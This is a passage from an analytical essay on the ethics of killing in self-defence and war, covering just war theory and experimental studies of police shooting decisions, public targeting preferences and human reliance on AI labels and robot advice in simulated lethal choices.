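The restrictive verdicts concern the defence of one person. If the psychotic man will kill all four soldiers, shooting him might be the lesser evil, though McMahan does not say how many lives must be at stake. Conscripts also differ in how responsible they are. McMahan discusses a boy of about 12 whom a militia has abducted, brutalized, lied to and drugged before sending him to fight, and treats him as not responsible at all, like the psychotic man.

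### Are soldiers equal targets?

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) treats most of these distinctions as irrelevant on the battlefield. Walzer defends "the moral equality of soldiers", the view that combatants on both sides have an equal right to kill one another. Soldiers who fight for an unjust cause do wrong only if they break the rules about how to fight, as *The Traditional Theory of the Just War* explains. For Walzer, soldiers become targets because they are dangerous to each other, so a conscript is as legitimate a target as a volunteer and has the same right to shoot back.

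McMahan replies in *Killing in War* (2009) that you do not lose your right to life by defending yourself against a wrongful attack. A soldier who resists an invasion has not made herself liable to be killed, so an invader who kills her wrongs her, even if he follows all the rules of war. The danger he is in does not justify him in killing her, any more than it would justify the hateful driver in the truck. Ignorance and duress may excuse him for fighting, but they do not usually make it permissible. McMahan still thinks the law should, for now, treat both sides alike, since most armies believe their cause is just.

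Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, objects that no threshold of responsibility gives this account acceptable results. If a little responsibility is enough for liability, a frightened conscript who has never fired his rifle is liable, but so are many civilians who voted for the war, pay for it or work in its factories. If liability requires a lot of responsibility, most civilians are not liable, but neither are many soldiers who were coerced or deceived, or who contribute almost nothing. Soldiers on the just side cannot tell which enemies these are, so they would have to risk killing many people who are not liable, or stop fighting even wars that are just in principle.

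McMahan has two partial answers. Killing a taxpayer rarely stops an attack, so it usually fails the necessity test. And when several people share responsibility for a threat and the harm cannot be divided, he thinks the most responsible person should bear it. These answers give civilians some protection from a low threshold, but they do not help a soldier in a trench tell which of the men opposite had a choice. Lazar's point about knowledge seems the more damaging half of his objection. In *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, Lazar (2017) nevertheless credits McMahan and other revisionists with radically undermining Walzer's defence of combatant equality.

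### Three ways a past killing can count

A past killing can be evidence that a man is about to attack, whether or not he was to blame for it. But people can apply that evidence to the wrong man. McMahan imagines the harmless twin of an escaped murderer, whose car breaks down at night. When the twin knocks at the nearest house for help, the terrified resident mistakes him for the murderer and lunges at him with a knife. The mistake is reasonable, but the twin has lost none of his rights and may defend himself. Soldiers whose system wrongly matches a shepherd to a killer's file would be in the resident's position.

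A past act can also make someone liable for a danger that still exists. Suppose a villain drives into a woman, destroys one of her vital organs and then crashes, knocking himself unconscious. She will die unless a surgeon gives her the villain's organ. McMahan thinks the surgeon may kill him for it, because he is culpably responsible for the fact that one of them must die. McMahan concedes that this seems worse than killing the villain while he was driving at her, and many readers will reject his conclusion. The law of war would forbid the killing, since an unconscious man is *hors de combat*. The argument would also rarely apply at a checkpoint, because killing a man who, say, buried a mine last night does not remove the mine.

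Finally, being liable to defensive force is different from deserving to die, because desert would give a reason to kill a person even when nobody needs to die. Thomson points out that if desert made it permissible to blow up the truck, you could do so even when shouting would stop the driver. She also asks what authority a private person has to punish anyone. A soldier at a checkpoint has no more authority to punish than a private person does, and hasn't heard the suspect's defence.

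McMahan shows how hard it is to limit liability once past guilt can substitute for a present threat. He considers whether you may shoot a man so that his body blocks another gunman's line of fire. He suspects that you may if the man is trying to kill you with a gun he does not know is empty. But the man might instead have tried this morning or a month ago, have attacked someone else last year, or be a murderer who has served his sentence and feels no remorse. McMahan finds no principled place to draw the line between these cases, and concludes that liability requires causal responsibility for an actual threat. Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, rejects that requirement, but also criticizes as ad hoc its defenders' use of desert to justify harming people who are not causally responsible.

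The man who killed a neighbour twenty years ago may have deserved a long sentence, but that gives the soldiers no reason to shoot him. Information about a man's past can help soldiers judge the threat he poses, but it can also make them angry at him. A soldier who reads that a man killed two of her comrades may fire sooner out of anger and believe that she was only assessing the risk.

### Sparing a lawful target

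George Orwell fought against Franco's forces in the Spanish Civil War. In an essay about the war, he describes an enemy soldier who jumped out of a trench and ran along the parapet, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell writes that he did not shoot, partly because he was a poor shot and wanted to get back to his own trench, and partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot fascists, but this man looked to him like a fellow creature.

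Walzer discusses the episode alongside other memoirs in which soldiers hold their fire, for instance because an enemy is bathing or smoking. He accepts that the rules of war permit shooting such men, but he thinks the soldiers' reluctance reveals something important about those rules, because an enemy who has briefly stopped fighting looks again like someone with a right to life.

Having to hold up his trousers does not change the man's cause, his responsibility or his past, and it affects the danger he poses only because his hands are full. On Walzer's theory he remained a legitimate target, so Orwell was free to spare him but not obliged to. Having a right to kill does not create a duty to kill, and Thomson likewise says that a person who may kill in self-defence may prefer to do nothing. Orwell would have had a duty to spare him if shooting him served no purpose or, on McMahan's account,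 if the man was not liable to be killed and no greater harm was at stake. Sparing him could also have been a lapse if he was carrying an order that would get Orwell's comrades killed, because they could fairly complain that Orwell had risked their lives to spare an enemy.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a different case in *Army of None* (2018). A girl of about five or six, with a few goats, circled his sniper team's position in the mountains of Afghanistan. The team concluded that she was scouting for fighters and reporting by radio, and fighters did come later. Scharre believes that the laws of war would have allowed them to shoot her, but nobody on the team suggested it.

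The theories disagree about the girl. Walzer's rule for combatants fits a small child badly, even if her scouting counts as taking part. Thomson's argument covers people who will themselves violate your right to life, and the girl was not going to kill anyone, though she was too involved to be a mere bystander. Her age is decisive on McMahan's and Otsuka's accounts, because a child of five or six is not morally responsible for an ambush. She keeps her right to life, so the team had a duty to spare her unless killing her was the lesser evil. It would be hard to show that it was if they could move away or prepare for an attack. The soldiers were therefore probably required to hold back, whereas Orwell's restraint was closer to a kindness he did not owe.

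### What the soldier can know

Under Walzer's theory, a soldier needs to know little about an enemy beyond whether he is a combatant and whether he has surrendered or been disabled. Under Thomson's, a defender needs to know that an attack is real and unjust and that she can't avoid it by other means. Under McMahan's, she also needs to know whether the attacker understands what he is doing and what choice he had, and in war she needs to know whose cause is just.

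The soldier may have no way to tell the psychotic man from the robber. McMahan considers a villain who aims an empty gun at a victim, when both reasonably believe it is loaded. On one view, the victim's belief justifies killing the villain. McMahan finds it more plausible that the killing is unjustified but fully excused. If he is right, a soldier who shoots the psychotic man because she takes him for the robber wrongs him but is not to blame.

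She cannot use this distinction in the four seconds before he fires, when all three men look the same, but the officer who sets up the checkpoint can use it by providing a wall to shelter behind and an interpreter with a loudspeaker, which would give her time to learn which man she is facing. The disagreement between the theories also matters more in practice when there is more time. A targeting staff with a week and a detailed file may learn that gunmen are holding a man's children, or that he left a psychiatric hospital last month, and then have to decide whether that is a reason to spare him.

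## Police experiments on weapons, past violence and mental illness

A police officer answering an emergency call usually knows something about the suspect before she sees him. A dispatcher may have told her what he looks like, what he is doing and whether he has a weapon. Researchers can vary this information while keeping the suspect's behavior the same, to measure how it affects her decision. Their clearest results concern warnings about weapons.

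### What the dispatcher passes on

In November 2014 someone called the emergency services about a person pointing a pistol at people in a Cleveland park. The caller said the pistol was "probably fake" and the person "probably a juvenile", but the dispatcher did not pass on either remark. Within seconds of arriving, an officer shot and killed Tamir Rice, a 12-year-old who had been playing with an airsoft pistol. *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac, 2018) suggests that the officer might have approached differently if he had heard the caller's doubts.

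Paul Taylor, a criminologist and former police officer, ran an experiment with more than 300 serving officers from 18 agencies in two American states to test how much a dispatcher's message affects the decision to shoot. Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the procedure. Each officer stood in front of a blank simulator screen with a laser pistol and heard a call about a possible trespasser, a white man walking around a house and peering in the windows. About 100 officers heard nothing else. Taylor randomly assigned the others to hear one of two updates, that the man appeared to be holding a gun or that he appeared to be talking on a cell phone.

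The screen then showed a man who matched the description, with his hands in his jacket pocket. After a few seconds he suddenly pulled out his right hand. About half the officers saw him point a phone at them, as if to film them, and the rest saw him point a handgun.

Among the officers who saw the phone, 62 per cent fired if they had heard about a gun, 28 per cent if they had heard no update and 6 per cent if they had heard about a phone. Every officer who saw the handgun fired.

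The accurate message cut mistaken shootings by more than three-quarters, and the false one more than doubled them. Officers therefore do use prior information, and whether it helps depends on whether it is true. Because officers were assigned to the messages at random, other differences between the groups, such as one having more nervous officers, are unlikely to explain the results. Only about 50 officers saw the phone after each message, so the three percentages represent roughly 31, 14 and 3 people. The differences are too large to put down to chance, but the exact rates are uncertain.

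Taylor blames confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes. In *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a press release from his university, he adds that officers did not simply favour their own safety, although others had predicted they would. If they had, more of the officers who expected a phone would have fired anyway.

It is harder to show that the officers gave the message too much weight. A rational officer would also be quicker to shoot after a report of a gun, provided such reports are usually true. How much quicker depends on how often dispatchers are right, and the officers in the experiment were not told that.

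The experiment also provides little evidence about officers failing to shoot an armed person, because every officer shot the man with the handgun. But Taylor noticed that officers who expected a phone shot him much later than the others, a delay that could be fatal to an officer on the street.

### How a warning changes the decision

Hearing about a gun might make an officer more inclined to shoot before she arrives, or it might only make her more likely to mistake a phone for a gun. Johnson and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with a simpler task. Participants saw photographs of men and had 650 milliseconds to press a button marked "shoot" if the man had a gun or "don't shoot" if he had something harmless, such as a wallet.

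Before each photograph, a message correctly stated the man's race and sex. On half the trials it also said that he was armed, which participants knew was generally but not always true. It was true 75 per cent of the time. When the message did not mention a weapon, only 25 per cent of the men were armed.

The researchers analysed the responses with an evidence-accumulation model, which treats a decision as a running total that moves between two limits:

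1. The total begins at a *starting point*. If this is closer to the "shoot" limit, the person is biased towards shooting before seeing anything.
2. The person looks at the man and takes in evidence, which moves the total up or down. The average speed and direction of this movement is the *drift rate*. A clearly visible gun moves the total quickly towards "shoot". The evidence is noisy, so the total also wobbles, and this is why people make mistakes.
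3. When the total reaches either limit, the person decides. The distance between the limits is the *threshold*. A cautious person has a higher threshold and needs more evidence, which makes her slower but more accurate.
4. The model adds some *non-decision time* for seeing the picture and moving a finger.

Let "don't shoot" be at 0 and "shoot" at α. The total starts at βα, where β is between 0 and 1, and after time *t* it averages βα + δ*t*, where δ is the drift rate. Ignoring the noise, a person facing an armed man reaches "shoot" after (1 − β)α/δ. If α is 1, β is 0.5 and δ is 2 per second, this time is a quarter of a second. Raising β to 0.6 shortens it to a fifth of a second, but so does raising δ to 2.5. Researchers therefore cannot tell a prior bias from a change in how people read the evidence by the speed of these responses alone. Johnson and colleagues instead fitted the model to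 the whole pattern of choices and response times, for armed and unarmed men.

In their last experiment, about 50 officers from a large Midwestern department did the task with these messages. They made the following errors:

| Message | Failed to shoot an armed man | Shot an unarmed man |
|---|---|---|
| Race, sex and "armed" | 14.5% | 21.7% |
| Race and sex only | 25.0% | 13.3% |

As in Taylor's experiment, the warning helped when it was true and did harm when it was false. According to the model, both effects came from a change in the drift rate. Evidence accumulated faster towards "shoot" when the man had a gun and more slowly towards "don't shoot" when he had a wallet. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a warning changes the question people ask themselves from what the man is holding to whether he is holding a gun.

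After a warning, the starting point for both officers and students moved closer to "don't shoot", the opposite of what Johnson and colleagues had predicted. To check that the model could detect a prior bias, they ran another experiment with 102 students. In one block, shooting an armed man earned 25 points and shooting an unarmed man lost only 5; in the other, the rewards favoured not shooting. The starting point moved as expected, from 0.497 when the rewards discouraged shooting to 0.535 when they encouraged it, so the unexpected result probably isn't a fault in the measure. The researchers guess that people knew the warning was unreliable and overcorrected, but they did not test this.

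Several participants said they had tried to ignore the warnings, but their results show that they failed. If a warning mainly changes how people interpret what they see, telling officers to be sceptical of dispatchers may not help much. It might help more for dispatchers to ask callers how sure they are and tell officers the answer, as Johnson and colleagues propose. Taylor recommends tactics that give officers more time to look.

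In the first experiment, the 51 officers made errors on about 15 per cent of trials, compared with about 21 per cent for the 102 students. According to the model, most of this difference came from officers being better at telling guns from other objects. That may be because of their training or because of the kind of people who join the police. *The MMRMA Deadly Force Project* (Aveni, 2008) found that officers' experience made little difference to their apparent readiness to shoot in ambiguous circumstances, but that the suspect's age, ethnicity, gender and clothing correlated with being shot.

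### Race and the limits of simulators

Psychologists developed the button-press task to study racial bias. Students doing the task under time pressure typically shoot unarmed Black men more often than unarmed white men. Johnson and colleagues found this pattern again when students had no advance information. The students shot 23 per cent of the unarmed Black men and 18 per cent of the unarmed white men. In the model, race affected how students accumulated evidence.

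Officers showed no significant racial bias in whom they shot, but when they had no advance information, their starting point was slightly closer to "shoot" for Black men. Johnson and colleagues think that officers' high thresholds hid this bias, and that it might affect decisions if officers had less time. The bias varied between officers, and for some it was up to four times the average.

When students and officers received a message first, these effects disappeared. Knowing a man's race two seconds in advance may give people time to suppress a stereotype. Johnson and colleagues caution that people could also infer from a message without a weapon warning that the man was probably unarmed, so the information about race may not be the only reason the effects disappeared.

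A more realistic experiment found the reverse of the usual bias. James, James and Vila (2016), in *The Reverse Racism Effect*, tested 80 patrol officers from Spokane, Washington, nearly all of them white. The officers wore their uniforms and carried modified pistols. They heard a short description of each call, then talked to life-size actors on a screen, who eventually pulled out a gun or something harmless. Officers took about 200 milliseconds longer to shoot armed Black suspects than armed white ones. They shot unarmed white suspects in 54 of 387 scenes (14 per cent) and unarmed Black suspects in 2 of 274 (1 per cent). James and colleagues describe this as slightly more than a threefold difference, but their counts imply a factor of about 19.

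Ninety-six per cent of these officers associated Black faces with weapons on a test of how quickly people pair faces with objects, but their scores did not predict whom they shot. James and colleagues think the officers hesitated because they had learned to fear the social and legal consequences of shooting a Black suspect.

They also argue that button-press studies reveal little about police shootings. Participants have to press a button to choose "don't shoot", whereas an officer who decides not to fire just doesn't pull the trigger. A person in a photograph cannot obey an order or reach slowly for a wallet, and officers are not allowed to shoot someone merely for having a gun. These are good objections to treating button presses as equivalent to shootings.

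However, the simulator study has its own weaknesses. Each officer saw at most seven unarmed white suspects and five unarmed Black suspects. Different actors played them, in films that James and colleagues matched but did not make identical. If one white actor pulled out his wallet more alarmingly than the others, that could produce much of the difference. The researchers checked whether errors clustered around particular officers but report no such check for particular films. Johnson and colleagues, by contrast, allowed for differences between the men in their photographs. The Spokane officers may also have behaved more carefully because researchers were watching, although nobody had told them that the study concerned race.

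The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. The Spokane officers knew something about each call and had time to watch and talk, and Johnson and colleagues found no bias against Black men when people had advance information. That could explain why the usual bias was absent in Spokane, but not why it reversed. Neither method settles how race affects real shootings, and studies of police records also disagree.

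The evidence that a weapon warning has an effect is stronger, because the effect appeared in both a button-press task and a simulator. The size of the effect is less certain. Officers in a simulator know that nobody can hurt them, and those in Taylor's experiment had to face a man who was already in front of them. An officer on a real call may be able to stop further away or get behind her car. Taylor's result therefore does not show that 62 per cent of officers on real calls would shoot a man with a phone after a false report of a gun.

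### A suspect's violent past

Neither Taylor nor Johnson and colleagues told officers about the suspect's past behavior. Johnson and colleagues mention that a history of violence might strengthen an officer's prior bias to shoot, but they did not test this. Their results give some reason to doubt it, because the warning they did test moved officers' starting point away from shooting.

An officer may be told in advance that a man has a gun, or that he has shot at police before. Both reports suggest that an attack is more likely, but only the first gives her an object to look for in his hand. The report of past violence might affect how she reads a sudden movement, or make her keep her distance, without making a phone look any more like a gun.

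An accurate record of violence can also mislead officers. In Taylor's experiment, the harmful message was false. Suppose the dispatcher correctly says that the man was convicted of shooting at an officer six years ago, and he then pulls out a phone. If more officers fire than would have without the message, checking the database for errors will not prevent those mistakes. A researcher could test this by adding such a message to Taylor's scene and varying how old the conviction was and whom the man had attacked. The results would show whether officers distinguish between a recent attack on police and an old attack on a neighbour, as the soldiers at the checkpoint should.

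### Knowing that a suspect is ill

Knowing that a person has a mental illness could make an officer more or less likely to use force. *Developing Community Co-designed Scenario-Based Training for Police Mental Health Crisis Response* warns that officers who recognize an illness may act on a stereotype of mentally ill people as violent and unpredictable, which makes force more likely. But *Measuring disparities in police use of force and injury* cites research in which police tended to see people with serious mental illness as less responsible for their crimes and more deserving of care.

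Watson, Corrigan and Ottati (2004), in *Police Responses to Persons With Mental Illness*, analysed surveys from 382 officers attending training courses in the Chicago area. Each officer read one of four short stories in which a man called Steve was a suspect, a victim, a witness or a person in need of help. About half also read that Steve had schizophrenia and that they had helped take him to hospital against his will three months earlier. The officers then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they would be to take various actions.

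In the story where Steve was the suspect, another man at a homeless shelter accused him of pushing him and tearing his coat. Knowing that Steve had schizophrenia made no significant difference to any of the officers' responses. Their average rating for arresting him was 2.26 if they knew about the diagnosis and 2.00 if they did not. Only 94 officers read this story, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Watson and colleagues suggest that officers may have less discretion when someone alleges an assault, or may have assumed that a man in a homeless shelter was mentally ill even when they weren't told so.

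Another possible explanation is that pity made some officers more lenient and fear made others stricter, which would leave the average almost unchanged. In an earlier analysis of the same stories, the researchers had found that officers who knew Steve had schizophrenia considered him less responsible and pitied him more, but also thought him more dangerous.

The diagnosis did matter when Steve was not a suspect. When he was stranded at a train station, officers were more likely to call a mental health agency if he had the diagnosis (3.24 against 2.39 without it). When he complained that his neighbour was peeping through his windows, they were less likely to warn the neighbour (2.60 against 3.33). When he had witnessed a hit-and-run, they were less willing to radio in his description of the car immediately (3.48 against 4.11) and more inclined to check it with others first. Checking is often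 sensible, but it takes time, and the officers had no reason to doubt Steve except his illness. The same doubt could matter in an armed confrontation, where the person who can explain why a man is not obeying orders may also have a psychiatric history.

None of the listed responses to the suspect involved physical force, and the officers were predicting their own behaviour. *Responding to crisis*, another study in which officers read about a mental health crisis, did include questions about force. Of about 200 officers, only two considered any physical force likely or ideal. The researchers point out that the story contained no clear crime and too little detail to justify force, and that officers had to answer from the information they had at that moment. The researchers also note that, in practice, police are more likely to use force against people with serious mental illness.

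These studies therefore do not show whether knowing that a man is mentally ill changes how an officer responds when he threatens her. An experiment could test this by showing officers a man with a knife who ignores an order to drop it, and telling only some of them that he is psychotic. It should record whether they shoot, how long they wait and what they say to him.

### Judging force that someone else used

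Jurors, police supervisors and people who watch a video online judge force after an officer has used it. They are in no danger, they can take their time, and they may know things about the civilian that the officer did not.

Baker (2023), in *EDP Informational-Frames Study*, set up two experiments with videos of confrontations between officers and civilians. ("EDP" is police shorthand for an emotionally disturbed person.) In the first, viewers learned that the civilian had a mental illness or a substance abuse problem, or learned nothing about him, and then judged the officer's use of force. In the second, some viewers learned that the officer already knew about the civilian's behaviour, and others learned that she did not. The comparison matters because American courts judge an officer by what she knew, while viewers may judge her by what they know. Baker's description includes no sample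 sizes or results, so the experiments do not yet show whether viewers make that mistake.

Earlier experiments suggest that a little context may not change viewers' minds. In *Police Officer-Civilian Confrontations Caught on Camera*, Baker and Bacharach (2017) showed people a short staged video of an arrest and asked whether the officer had used excessive force. In one study they warned viewers that the clip was a brief part of a longer event, and in another they explained why the officer had acted. Neither statement had any apparent effect, although answers varied with viewers' demographic characteristics. But neither statement concerned illness or drugs, and a general warning that something is missing is much weaker than a fact about the person.

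In *Procedurally just policing and persons in behavioral crises*, Roche, Jones and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public how fairly police had treated someone in a crisis. Force lowered these ratings whether mental illness or substance use had caused the crisis, and tactics from crisis-intervention training raised them. Anger helped to explain these reactions, but fear did not. An officer at the scene is more likely to be afraid than someone judging from a distance, so a person who condemns a shooting might still have fired in the officer's place.

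## Experiments on decisions to kill in war, with and without machine advice

People who watch a police video judge one officer and one civilian, while voters who support or oppose an attack abroad usually know much less about the people it will kill. Researchers can use a survey to tell voters something about those people and measure whether the information changes their minds.

### How civilians choose between attacks

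Dill and Schubiger, in *Attitudes toward the Use of Force* (2021), asked 3,000 American adults about an invasion of a fictional country called Esor. Some read that terrorists in Esor were about to attack the United States, some read that the terrorists posed no known threat, and the rest read neither. Each person then saw five pairs of possible attacks and chose one from each pair. The researchers randomly varied the target, how much the attack would help win the war, how many civilians it would kill, and whether those civilians played no part in the war, produced food for Esor's troops or worked in munitions factories.

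If respondents thought about liability as McMahan does, they would have preferred attacks that endangered munitions workers to attacks that endangered people with no part in the war, at least when the United States had a just cause. Dill and Schubiger found no consistent sign of that. Respondents did follow some distinctions in the laws of war, although the survey never mentioned law. They were about 8 percentage points more likely to choose an attack if its target was a military commander than if it was a civilian member of the government, and they preferred attacks that killed fewer civilians. An imminent threat made them more willing to support the invasion, but it did not have the effect that McMahan's theory predicts on how they compared attacks. When they compared strategies for the whole war, only the aim of keeping American soldiers alive overrode the legal and moral considerations.

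Earlier surveys weakly support the same conclusion. According to Dill and Schubiger, Sagan and Valentino did not find that civilians' liability affected support for an attack. Benbaji, Falk and Feldman found that Israelis' support varied with how the victims were described, but could not tell whether people were responding to the word "civilian" or to what the victims had contributed to the war.

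So ordinary people seem to care more about which category a person belongs to than about how responsible he is. This doesn't refute McMahan, who thinks many common intuitions about killing are mistaken. The survey also left out some facts that matter most on his account. Respondents learned that a civilian worked in a munitions factory, but not whether she had any choice. Dill and Schubiger omitted this because an attacking army would be unlikely to know it. They also largely set aside how people judge enemy soldiers, so their results don't show whether the public shares Walzer's view that soldiers on both sides are moral equals.

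### An Australian experiment with labelled video

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues tested whether a gunner's decision about a particular person in front of him changes when software labels what he sees. This software, called "vision AI", detects objects in video and names them on the screen.

The participants were 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, most of them in their third year. Each played a gunner operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They watched clips of about 20 seconds, moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot. They learned in a briefing that civilians in the area carried weapons, so a weapon alone did not identify an enemy. They could open fire only after positively identifying hostile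 intent.

The researchers filmed actors in two sets of scenes. In the first, someone came out of a cabin and approached one of the colleagues, wearing military or civilian clothing and holding a rifle or a camera. In the second, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had labels that imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial system. The labels were accurate in half of these clips. The rest had no labels. Each cadet saw six clips from each set in random order.

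The researchers counted shooting as correct if the person had a weapon, and holding fire as correct if they had a camera or phone. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe the armed figures as real threats who, for example, took aim at friendly forces. So none of the clips showed someone armed but harmless, like the shepherd with a rifle.

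In the first round, 54 cadets watched clear footage, and the labels had no detectable effect. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see the objects too well to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips and showed them to 27 other cadets. The labels still had no detectable effect.

The table gives the estimates from their statistical model, with standard errors in brackets. A positive number means the feature made a correct decision more likely.

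| | Rifle or camera, clear | Rifle or camera, blurred | Gun or phone, clear | Gun or phone, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.84 (0.17) | −0.14 (0.21) | 2.98 (0.28) | 2.94 (0.44) |
| Camera or phone instead of a weapon | −1.72 (0.18) | −1.67 (0.22) | −0.29 (0.25) | −1.06 (0.39) |
| Civilian instead of military clothing | −0.27 (0.15) | 0.02 (0.21) | | |
| Man instead of woman | | | 0.55 (0.27) | 0.82 (0.34) |
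| Correct label | 0.00 (0.21) | 0.14 (0.30) | 0.44 (0.39) | −0.27 (0.40) |
| No label | 0.14 (0.21) | −0.55 (0.31) | −0.15 (0.34) | 0.29 (0.43) |

These numbers give the probability of a correct decision as 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* is the baseline plus the estimate for each feature that is present. For the object, clothing and gender, the estimate is subtracted if the opposite is present. A false label subtracts the sum of the two label estimates.

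For a person in military clothing with a rifle and a false label, in clear footage, the total is 0.84 + 1.72 + 0.27 − 0.14 = 2.69, which gives a probability of about 94 per cent. If the person has a camera instead of a rifle, the total falls to 0.84 − 1.72 + 0.27 − 0.14 = −0.75 and the probability to 32 per cent. The report's figures, calculated before rounding, are 93.69 and 32.14 per cent.

None of the label estimates is statistically significant. In the clear footage, cadets decided correctly in 78.6 per cent of clips with correct labels, 78.2 per cent of those with no labels and 75.9 per cent of those with false ones. In the blurred footage they did best with false labels (72.2 per cent), followed by correct labels (69.4) and none (66.7). (Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues assign these percentages to the rifle-and-camera clips alone, but they average to the totals that the report gives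 for both sets together.)

There were only about 216 decisions for each kind of label in the clear round and 108 in the blurred one. A rough calculation, which ignores that each cadet made several decisions, puts the advantage of correct over false labels between −5 and +11 percentage points with clear footage and between −15 and +10 with blurred footage. So correct labels might have helped somewhat or done some harm. But the results make it unlikely that cadets were simply obeying the labels.

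### Did the cadets hesitate to shoot?

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting. When the right decision was to hold fire, cadets made it 96.1 per cent of the time in the clear footage and 86.0 per cent in the blurred footage. When the right decision was to shoot, they made it only 68.9 and 62.8 per cent of the time.

This is hard to reconcile with the model, in which cadets almost always shot the person with the rifle and usually shot the person with the camera too. The percentages make more sense if they show how often each kind of decision was correct, so that cadets were right in 96.1 per cent of the cases where they held fire and 68.9 per cent of those where they shot. The caption of the report's chart, which says it separates the results by "participant decision", also fits this reading.

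Cadets decided correctly in 77.6 per cent of the clear clips. For the researchers' interpretation to be correct, shooting would have to be right in 68 per cent of those clips (0.689*a* + 0.961(1 − *a*) = 0.776, where *a* is the share of clips in which shooting was right) and in 72 per cent of the blurred ones. But the experiment was designed so that half the people had weapons.

On the other reading, 68 per cent is the share of clips in which cadets fired. The remaining numbers then follow:

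| Out of 100 decisions | Clear footage | Blurred footage |
|---|---|---|
| Shot an armed person | 47 | 45 |
| Shot an unarmed person | 21 | 27 |
| Held fire at an unarmed person | 31 | 24 |
| Held fire at an armed person | 1 | 4 |

In the footage, 48 or 49 of every 100 people were armed, close to the planned half. Cadets shot about 41 per cent of the unarmed people in the clear footage and 52 per cent in the blurred footage. They rarely failed to shoot an armed person.

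The model also supports this reading. Averaged over clothing and labels, it implies that cadets viewing clear footage decided correctly 93 per cent of the time for a rifle and 29 per cent for a camera. The average of the two is 61 per cent, which implies an error rate of 39 per cent, and the report gives 38.9. For blurred footage, the model implies an error rate of 52 per cent, and the report gives 51.0.

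The researchers therefore seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion from their percentages. The cadets shot the person with the camera about 71 per cent of the time in clear footage and about 86 per cent in blurred footage. They did much better with phones, sparing people who held one about 94 per cent of the time in clear footage and 87 per cent in blurred footage, according to the model's estimates. The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers meet unfamiliar objects in real operations. They think the shape confused people, which seems likely. But a cadet who could not tell what the object was had not positively identified hostile intent, so the briefing required him to hold fire.

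### Clothing, gender and body language

The report marks the effect of civilian clothing in the clear footage as significant at the 5 per cent level, but the estimate is −0.27 with a standard error of 0.15. The ratio of the two is 1.8, below the 1.96 or so that the usual two-sided test requires, and the *p*-value is about 0.07. Rounding can't explain the difference, since the unrounded ratio could be at most about 1.9. A one-sided test would make the clothing effect significant, but it would do the same for the effect of having no label in the blurred rifle-and-camera clips (−0.55, with a standard error of 0.31), which the researchers do not mark as significant. The evidence that clothing mattered is therefore weak, and in the blurred footage the estimate is close to zero.

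A more basic difficulty with clothing is that the model predicts whether a cadet made the correct decision, not whether he fired. If cadets were more reluctant to shoot people in civilian clothes, they would make more mistakes when the person had a rifle and fewer when the person had a camera, and these effects would partly cancel out. The experiment could therefore have found no effect of clothing on correctness even if clothing strongly affected whom cadets shot.

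The same goes for gender. Cadets made correct decisions more often about men than about women (97 per cent against 92 per cent in one comparison with clear footage). The report's text gives the opposite direction, but its tables are clear. The published estimates do not show whether cadets were slow to shoot armed women or quick to shoot unarmed ones. Labels do not have this problem, because a false label points to the wrong decision whatever the person is holding.

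After the experiment, cadets said that the limits of AI had made them concentrate on what an automated system would struggle to interpret, particularly body language and movement. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues see the cadets' reliance on their own judgement as a reason to keep humans involved in the use of autonomous weapons.

The remarks are evidence that the cadets thought they were reading body language, but much weaker evidence that this helped, because they usually shot the person with the camera. Raising a camera can look like aiming a rifle, so attention to movement may have misled them. The researchers did not vary body language separately from the object, so they could not measure how much reading it helped.

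The cadets' confidence wasn't a good guide to their accuracy either. After each clip they said whether they felt they had made the right decision, and large majorities said yes even when they had been wrong. They made more mistakes with the blurred footage than the clear footage, but were more confident about their decisions.

### A robot that disagrees at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) got a very different result in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Their participants often changed a decision to kill because a robot disagreed with them, even though the robot's advice was random.

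The task simulated a drone mission. Participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings, each for 650 milliseconds. A tick on a photograph meant that enemies were there and a tilde (~) meant civilians. One of the photographs then reappeared without its symbol. Each trial continued as follows:

1. The participant said whether the photograph had shown enemies or civilians, and rated her confidence from 0 to 100.
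2. The robot agreed or disagreed. It disagreed in half the trials, regardless of who was right.
3. She answered again and gave a new confidence rating.
4. She decided whether to fire a missile.

Participants first saw pictures of children and of the damage done by a drone strike. The robot told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

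The first experiment used 135 students, and the second used 423 American adults who took part online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67.3 per cent in the second. They reversed the decision to kill about as often. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their answer.

Participants' first answers were correct in 72.1 per cent of trials in the first experiment and 65.0 per cent in the second. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8 and 41.3 per cent respectively. The robot agreed in the other half of trials and changed almost nothing there, so the loss across all trials was about half as large. Following the robot lowered accuracy because people were usually right the first time. If someone answers correctly in 72 per cent of trials, a robot that contradicts her at random is right in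 only 28 per cent of the trials where it disagrees.

The participants could not have known this. Suppose a woman is 55 per cent sure that she saw an enemy symbol, and she believes that the robot is right 70 per cent of the time. If the robot identifies civilians, and its errors are independent of hers, the weight for her own answer is 0.55 × 0.30 = 0.165 and the weight for the robot's is 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.315, so she should switch, given what she believes. Her mistake is to believe that the robot is competent without evidence.

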